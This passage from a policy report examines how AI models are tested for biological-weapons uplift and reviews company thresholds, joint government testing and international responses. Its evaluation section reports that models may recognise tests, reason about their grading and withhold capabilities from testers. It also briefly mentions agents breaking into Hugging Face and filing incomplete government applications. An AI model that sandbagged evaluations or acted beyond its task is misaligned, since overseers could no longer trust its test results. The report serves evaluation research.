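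The result may understate the risk, because participants used models from mid-2025 and models have since become better at both answering questions and completing long tasks. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never showed a model an image of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Anthropic ran a newer planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise worked with and without the model. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card, no participant produced a plan that expert graders judged both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out. That trial provides more evidence about advanced users than the Boston trial does, but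 none about laboratory skill.

### How many people a trial needs

Before the Boston trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and a trial with few successes can easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

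A standard formula gives the size that a new trial would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times in five. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

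n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317

So a trial needs roughly 320 people per group, or 640 in all, which is more than four times as many as took part in Boston. A test that looks only for an increase, as the Boston researchers used, would bring this down to about 250 per group. Other targets give very different answers:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
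| 30% | 60% | about 40 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% (1.4 times) | about 1,640 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

The more realistic and difficult the task, the fewer people succeed without help and the larger the trial has to be. Researchers can use fewer participants if they measure an earlier step that more people complete, such as growing cells. But then they need another reason to believe that progress on that step makes the whole project more likely to succeed.

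A large developer could afford such a test. If 640 people each attended 39 four-hour sessions, as in Boston, they would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed $25 an hour, paying them would cost about $2.5 million, and staff, space and materials would add to that. Time is a bigger obstacle. The Boston trial took eight weeks, whereas Hassabis's proposed review would take up to 30 days. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended.

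Suppose a rule said that a model fails if a trial finds a statistically significant increase in success. The mid-2025 models would have passed, and so would many models that are more dangerous, because a small trial rarely finds a significant increase. A developer that wanted to pass would have a reason to recruit as few people as possible.

If the rule instead required the trial to rule out a doubling of the success rate, the same models would have failed on the same data, because the interval for the main outcome ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI. That rule is safer and encourages larger trials, but it would also hold back harmless models until someone paid for a trial large enough to clear them.

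A standard would therefore work better if it used laboratory trials occasionally, to learn how scores on the faster tests relate to the help a model gives real people. If a trial showed that a model with certain scores helped novices a great deal, testers could treat similar scores in later models as a warning.

### The companies' thresholds

Developers already use test results to decide how dangerous a model is, but each has its own scale. Anthropic labels its levels of chemical and biological capability CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. Google DeepMind has a single level that also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's definitions below date from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025, and the companies sometimes revise their frameworks.

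| Developer | Known weapons or less skilled users | Novel weapons or expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known weapons | CB-2: able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could complete the whole process without human help |
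| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High are similar capability levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* treats GPT-5.6 Sol and its sister model Luna as High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Both companies say they "treat" the model as having reached the level, which lets them apply safeguards without first proving that the safeguards are necessary.

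Anthropic's and OpenAI's upper levels differ more than their lower ones. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace a leading specialist, while OpenAI asks whether it could enable an expert to do something new. A model with excellent knowledge but poor judgement might help an expert do something new without being able to replace a specialist, because the expert would supply the judgement.

This is close to how evaluators describe recent models. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview below CB-2 partly because it tended to over-complicate plans and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. The two companies' definitions would allow one to put the other's model in a higher class, but these findings don't prove that it would, and neither company has published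 such a comparison.

The wording of a threshold matters within one company too. CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In 2026 Anthropic changed it to require a functional substitute for world-leading expertise, and called this a clarification. In June the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold. The system card, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That assessment might have been enough to put the model in the higher class under a threshold based on significant help to experts.

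### What a common standard has to settle

A standard could focus on novices who want to make a known weapon or on experts who want to make a new one. There are far more novices, so even a small increase in each one's chance of success could matter. Experts need much less help, and they know when a model is wrong. SecureBio thought that GPT-5.5's tendency to withhold practical details probably limited its value to novices but might still leave it useful to experienced people. A standard needs tests for both groups, because a good result for one is weak evidence about the other.

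A common test would have to specify what a model is compared with. OpenAI's definition uses the tools of 2021. Comparing a model with everything available today, including other AI models, would usually show a smaller effect, and the danger could grow without any model failing the test. For example, if five successive models each make people 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the one before, each adds little, but together they multiply the chance of success by about 2.5. Supporters of today's baseline can argue that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable one.

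Testers should report comparisons with both the fixed baseline and today's baseline. The first shows how far the danger has grown, and the second shows how much of it a government could prevent by stopping this release. Testers also need to control which materials the comparison group can use. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, every participant got the key scientific paper, and AI made no significant difference.

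Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of the company's newest model. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards in biology and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with different safeguards, so a single score could not represent both.

SecureBio therefore measures capabilities and safeguards separately. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, and for some tests it used a version that had not learned to refuse. That version set a new record on a task that involves getting past DNA order screening, while the launch version refused the task. After the model's limited release, SecureBio tested its safeguards. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk requests.

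A standard also has to specify how refusals count towards a capability score. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on dangerous human pathogens but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. If refusals count as wrong answers, the model appears to know little. If testers leave them out, its score is based on a small and perhaps unusually easy set of questions.

A model's results depend on how hard testers try, since it usually does better with more time, better tools and more skilful instructions. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities at the maximum reasoning effort, and its *GPT-5.6* system card shows how performance changes with effort instead of giving a single score. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers questioned one of Anthropic's tests and estimated that human participants got two to ten times the resources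 the model did, though they agreed that the model was probably below CB-2.

One reason to test with maximum effort is that a determined attacker will not stop after one attempt. But effort has no natural limit, so testers with different budgets would get different results for the same model. A standard could fix several budgets and require a score at each. If the score were still rising at the largest budget, testers would know they had not found the model's limit.

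**Later changes to open-weight models.** Reflection's open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That figure describes the model before any user alters it, so a test of an open-weight model should include versions the testers have altered.

People disagree about how far testers should go in altering a model. Developers can argue that no developer could pass a test against every possible alteration, and that someone who adds a lot of new biological training has in effect built a new model. Biosecurity specialists can reply that one skilled person could make the change and share the result with thousands of others. A workable rule would limit testers to what a small, competent team could do with a stated amount of money and data, and raise that limit as training gets cheaper.

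**Models that recognise a test.** A model that suspects it is being tested might behave more cautiously than usual or hide what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons about how OpenAI will grade it. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 examines a biology test's files and other contents to judge what the user intends, and often refuses when the contents don't match the stated purpose. This is a useful safeguard, but it means a score may depend on how convincing the test looks.

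A model that withholds biological information from testers may also withhold it from attackers, which would partly limit the risk of misuse. This offers little protection if the model withholds the information only when it detects testers, or if an attacker can alter the model. Testers can compare its answers on dangerous subjects with its answers on equally difficult harmless ones. A sharp drop in performance only on the dangerous subjects would suggest that the model was withholding information.

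Publishing the test questions could lead developers to train on them, even by accident, and could reveal hazardous biological information. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, a few participants found questions from two public tests online. But keeping the questions secret prevents outside scientists from correcting the answers and gives foreign governments little reason to trust a test written by Americans.

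Developers already share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. TakeOverBench gives this as a reason to treat the test as the nearest thing to a common measure. A wider standard could have a public method and some harmless public examples, with the real questions held by a few trusted institutions from different countries and replaced regularly. Everyone would also have to use the same version. SecureBio scores models on both the full VCT and its text-only questions, and the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

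Each developer currently decides what its own test results mean. *RSP Evaluations*, another set of notes on Anthropic's system card, reports that the company has moved from strict pass-or-fail limits towards an overall assessment of risk. It has a good scientific reason, because its newer models do so well on many of the tests that the scores no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. But a company can more easily bend an overall assessment towards the answer it wants. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic's conclusion depended on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and they saw no sign that any third party had checked it.

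A fixed pass mark would be more predictable and harder to change after a bad result, but nobody yet knows what score it should be. Independent evaluators have made more progress on how to conduct a test. SecureBio assesses every model under rules that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with independent testing. Such rules can make results comparable between countries, including when governments test models jointly.

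Scientists can estimate how much a model would raise an attacker's chance of success, and how uncertain that estimate is, but the estimate doesn't determine how large an increase a society should accept in return for faster medical research. A government can make that choice and be held accountable for it. A developer that sets its own pass mark has a conflict of interest, because it profits when its model passes.

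## Shared testing arrangements that already exist

Governments and companies have agreed on a good deal about testing since 2023, and some of it closely resembles what Amodei asked the Security Council for. But none of the arrangements now in place includes a public pass mark for biology.

### Promises at Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration there along with the EU, and New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says they were "especially concerned" about the risks of frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration commits them to very little on testing and sets no binding rules for developers. It says developers of unusually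 powerful models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through tests, and encourages companies to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities.

A smaller group went further on the summit's second day. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledged that governments should ensure that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. The governments planned to share results, where safe, with other countries where a model would be used. They also planned to develop shared standards "in due course", according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). That is close to what Amodei requested three years later. The text is a chair's statement, which is weaker than a signed declaration, and China was not in this group.

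The plan led to joint testing in late 2024, when the American and British safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Both tests included biology. This is the closest that governments have come to a common biological test. The developers had volunteered, and neither institute could have stopped a release.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a second summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. They promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure those risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories, alongside the large American developers.

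Nobody can enforce the commitments, and each company sets its own thresholds and designs its own tests. A company can therefore hardly break the central promise unless its model fails one of those tests.

The promise to publish a framework is easier to check, and not all signatories have kept it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that later signatories had brought the total to 20 by February 2025, when the frameworks were due. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, so eight signatories were ten months late. xAI published a draft on time but missed its own deadline for the final version.

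Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before it published the model's safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

The record on biological weapons is better than it looks from the number of frameworks alone, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have had some of the most capable models, all publish thresholds for them. The commitments have much less effect on developers that never signed. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, was not on the February 2025 list.

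The UK government announced that countries at the Seoul summit had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. It gave the example of AI helping someone acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The countries were to discuss proposals before the next summit, in Paris. That summit ended in February 2025 without any shared thresholds, and the companies' definitions still differ.

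### What the safety institutes found when they tested together

The government bodies that test AI models have had a joint network since November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology.

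Membership creates no duty to test anything, and a bad result in a joint exercise has no consequences for the developer. The exercises exist to compare methods. The network has published three:

- **November 2024:** The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that was already public. They tested it on two separate software platforms to see how well the tools worked together, as the Singapore AISI describes.
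- **February 2025:** Members checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
- **July 2025:** Members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

None of the three exercises dealt with biological weapons. The United States helped to lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either of the later exercises. Its absence is serious because most of the leading closed models are American.

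The July 2025 exercise best shows the problems a common standard would face. For the part on fraud and leaks, the institutes used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents behaved safely in no more than about 57% of cases in any language with one model, and 35% with the other. A few combinations of model and risk reached 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversation. The institutes warn that the models and topics differed between the exercises and the dataset was small, so the comparison only suggests that agents are harder to keep safe.

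They also used two AI models as judges. The judges' marks differed from those of human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. Automatic marking is cheap, and a standard that covered every frontier model would probably need it. With error rates that high, whether a model passed could depend on which judge the tester chose.

For cybersecurity, the British, Australian and EU teams ran the same two benchmarks on the same two models from the same starting settings, then varied different settings. Raising the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process in each attempt produced almost no extra successes. The teams also found that the agents had run into software faults in the test environment in 13–40% of the tasks they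 failed.

These lessons apply to biology too. If two countries test the same model at different temperature settings, they may get different scores even if neither makes a mistake. A fault in the test environment makes a model look less capable than it is, which is more harmful than overestimating it in a test for dangerous capability.

An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examined the published record of what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the July 2025 exercise, but the lead institute ran them and used its own scoring method. Canada, a much richer country, also has no published record of running a model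 in any of the exercises.

Adan and colleagues caution that the documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose this division of work. They also found that automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Their findings matter for any global standard because a government that can't run a test itself has to trust another government's result, and China and the United States are unlikely to trust each other's.

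The network's members have since drawn on their experience to agree on eight principles for evaluations, which they did at their San Diego meeting in 2025, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, evaluators should, among other things, state their purpose in advance, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and include estimates of uncertainty. Members did not settle how flexible a common report template should be or whether every test needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm.

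That question is central to testing for biological risks, because two institutes with different ideas about how a model's good answers could lead to a working weapon would choose different tests.

The network's first full guidance document followed in 2026, when members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping records. The guidance is meant for independent evaluators in any country and is probably the closest thing to a common international standard for testing, but it doesn't specify which biological questions to ask or what score is too high.

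Secrecy will limit what members can test together. Canada's institute argued in a companion paper for as much openness as possible, except for hazardous details such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear datasets. The exception is sensible, but members would need a secure way to share biological tests with each other. No fourth joint exercise had appeared by November 2026, and the network's stated priority is AI agents.

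### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers have done more shared work on biology than the network has. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the Forum published a draft system for classifying biological safety tests and suggested how much detail to report to different audiences. Its members also agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their safeguards and worrying new capabilities.

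Developers also share the Virology Capabilities Test through the Forum. But member companies fund the Forum, and it can't require them to run a test, publish a score or hold back a model. The Forum's classification could still be useful to a public body writing a standard.

### The EU's binding rules

The EU has the most complete binding system. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. For a new model above 10^25 operations, the process works roughly as follows:

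1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it.
2. The developer tests the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user might, and reduces any systemic risks it finds.
3. After release, the developer reports serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
4. If the Commission needs more information or suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so.
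5. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it. They must also decide whether the model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead.

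The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter in biology because few organisations have the necessary expertise.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, although the Act applies to Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

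European law therefore requires developers to test models before release and lets the Commission act on a bad result. Developers don't have to wait for approval, and each sets its own level of acceptable risk until the Commission objects. The power to recall is also much weaker for open-weight models. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model in the first four months of these powers, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will use them.

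The AI Office also links European law to the shared testing. It was one of the three network members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the July 2025 exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). If the network agreed on a good biological test, the AI Office could use it to judge whether a developer had met its legal obligations, which would give an advisory method some legal force in Europe.

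### State laws in the United States

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

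New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Legislation in Illinois also requires disclosure.

The California and New York laws bind developers but don't let the state block a model because of a test result. Each state can fine a company for failing to publish or report, or for making false statements. California's limit is $1 million per violation. The EU's limit is 3% of revenue, which would be almost $2 billion at Anthropic's rate of revenue in the summer of 2026.

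California's law could still help an international standard spread. It requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards in their frameworks, so a developer that ignored a widely accepted biological test would have to explain that publicly. But the state rules may not last. In June 2026, members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026).

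### The voluntary route in Washington

The US government relies on agreements with developers to test their models. Its testing centre, CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their terms. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

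Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part in the testing, and some of it can happen in classified settings. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the tests cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons. This is the strongest existing example of outside testing for biological risks before release.

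CAISI has no permanent standing in law, and a developer can release a model even after a bad test result. The centre is also exposed to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Other governments would have reason to question how neutral such a body could be as a judge in an international system.

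President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a separate process. It told agencies to build a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or approval, and it does not mention biology.

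The administration finished the detailed framework in August and showed it to companies, but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

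The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models and leave the final decision to the agencies. This would help with technical mistakes but do little for foreign governments, because the test would remain an American secret.

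The administration can stop a model without a testing law. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen their security before allowing them back, Fortune reports. The case suggests that American testing is not purely voluntary. It is a poor model for a common standard, though, because Anthropic had no published test from which to learn the requirements in advance.

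The one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026 deals with biology more directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies agreed to monitor models during training and deployment for dangers that include biological and chemical threats. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also lists an internal team that checks whether these controls work, and outside audits and evaluations. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta signed it but was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May.

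Two months later, the most visible related step was that embedded evaluators had arrived at Anthropic and OpenAI, as both companies had promised before the accord. The government had also begun to consider firmer rules. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report, until the start of February 2027. Clayton said on 17 October that the force was considering mandatory incident reports, after Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a government website during tests. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

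The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026) and has no role in testing models before release.

### How much of a common standard exists

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Binding? | Testing before release? | Biology? | If a model fails |
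|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration and testing statement | 29 countries and the EU; a smaller group for the testing statement | No | Planned in the testing statement | Named as a concern | Nothing specified |
| Seoul commitments | 20 organisations by February 2025 | No | By the company | Depends on the company's framework | The company has promised to hold it back |
| International network | Testing bodies of nine countries and the EU | No | Not a feature of the joint exercises | Not in the joint exercises | No consequence |
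| Frontier Model Forum | Leading developers, mostly American | No | By each company | Yes | The company decides |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the largest models offered in the EU | The Act binds; signing the code is voluntary | By the developer, and by outsiders under the code, with exceptions | Yes | The Commission can restrict or recall it and fine the developer |
| California and New York laws | Large developers | Yes; New York's from January 2027 | By the developer, which publishes its results | Yes | No power to block it; fines for breaking the disclosure rules |
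| CAISI agreements | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | No | By the government | Yes | The government gives advice and the company decides |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | No | By the government, for up to 30 days | No | No published consequence |
| White House accord | Six American companies | No | Internal controls and outside audits | Yes | The company is expected to fix it |

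The scientific and administrative parts of a common standard are fairly well developed. Several governments have expert testers, developers are used to handing over unreleased models, and ten members of a network have agreed on how to run and report a test. The American and British institutes have also jointly tested a model's biological capabilities before its release.

Existing shared testing arrangements lack most of what would make them a standard for biological weapons. Governments have no shared set of biological questions and no agreed level of uplift at which a model should fail. No government has to accept another's result, so a developer could pass in one country and face a new test with different settings in the next. Only the EU has a law that clearly lets a public authority withdraw a general-purpose model because of its risks, and that law applies only in the European market.

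The network could begin to fill the first gap without a treaty or any new legal power. Its members could run a joint biological testing exercise on a model that is already public, keep the questions confidential, and publish how much their scores differed. Agreeing on a pass mark would be much harder, and a global one would have to involve China.

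## How governments responded

RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 ended without an agreement among governments or a common limit on the pace of AI development. Altman asked in the chamber for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, as OpenAI had said he would. Amodei wanted evaluation systems that would let states assess the models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Press accounts record no government accepting or rejecting Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons. Most speakers dealt with the more basic question of whether countries should make rules for AI together.

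### What states said in New York

The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, The Indian Express reports. The Korea Times reports that he also promised to encourage AI and to "watch it closely through the Department of Justice", which set up its AI task force six weeks later. He claimed a large lead over China and said he would keep it.

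Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, explained the reasoning to the Council: "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted the Council and similar bodies to help countries share best practices and build their own expertise. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

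Clark started from nearly the same premise in 2023, when he told the Council that governments couldn't hold developers to account unless they could test the developers' models. Anthropic concludes that governments need common tests, while Kratsios concludes that each government should build its own expertise and decide for itself.

His view of what should be done first is reasonable. Kenya and Canada took part in the testing network's joint exercises, but there is no published record of either country running a model itself, and a treaty would not have given them the staff to do so. But a government may know exactly how much a domestic company's model helps a weapon maker and still decline to restrict the model, even though other countries would also suffer if an epidemic followed.

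The United States has also been willing to accept international rules on biological weapons themselves. It asked for what became Resolution 1540, and in 2025 Trump offered to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. A proposal worded as a rule about biological weapons might meet less American resistance than one worded as a rule about AI. This is an inference, and American doubts in Geneva about "legally-binding" measures count against it.

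Russia also wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep humans in control of AI. Its deputy representative said any international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. A consensus rule would let any participant block a decision, as it does in the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention.

France was the most ambitious of the governments whose statements the press reported. Barrot said that AI's capabilities must not outpace people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN. France could convene the meeting, but it can't make the leading developers comply because they are American and Chinese.

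Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that governments could not rely on technology companies to keep people safe. Hürriyet Daily News reports that he promised to make AI a main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 brings together the largest economies, including the United States, China, India and Russia. It works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so Britain could not use it to impose a testing rule. But Britain could use the year to get American and Chinese ministers to endorse the testing methods it already coordinates through the international network, which China has not joined.

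China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI. He asked countries to "attach equal importance to development and security". China is much friendlier than the United States to a UN role, but Fu's reported remarks included no offer to submit Chinese models to outside tests. He had come closest to the subject of the ban in March, when he said "non-proliferation is a global challenge" at a Council briefing on the committee that monitors Resolution 1540, according to China Daily's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026).

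### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

While the Council was meeting, the United States and China were negotiating separately. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States that week, and on 25 September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

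The United States and China describe their agreement to hold an AI dialogue differently. The American version comes from *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and Bessent's later remarks. The Chinese version comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

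| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| First session | Due by November | Held during the trade talks of 20–23 September |
| Purpose | To protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Relation to wider rules | Trump rejects global control of AI | A step towards global governance with the UN at its centre |

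The difference over the name is mostly political. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". The difference in the last row of the table matters more. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI to benefit everyone and said the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. If Washington sees the dialogue as an alternative to UN rules and Beijing sees it as a step towards them, they will disagree as soon as anyone proposes extending its results to other countries.

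The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, under Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Both men have direct access to their presidents, but neither runs the agencies that would investigate a biological attack or test a model for dangerous knowledge of viruses.

Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent thought future talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Neither government is reported to have come closer to Amodei's first request. The focus on non-state actors is right, since both states have already renounced biological weapons and share a reason to fear private groups that have not.

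For biological misuse, the incident channel's value depends on what counts as an incident. The Korea Times reports that before the summit the two sides had discussed a system for incidents serious enough to concern national security. When agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could report the attack. But suppose a Chinese developer found a customer abroad using its model to plan work on a dangerous virus. China would have something to report only if "incident" included serious attempts at misuse as well as harm already done. In that case, a warning might reach the police in time. If the customer ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer wouldn't see the misuse and so couldn't warn anyone.

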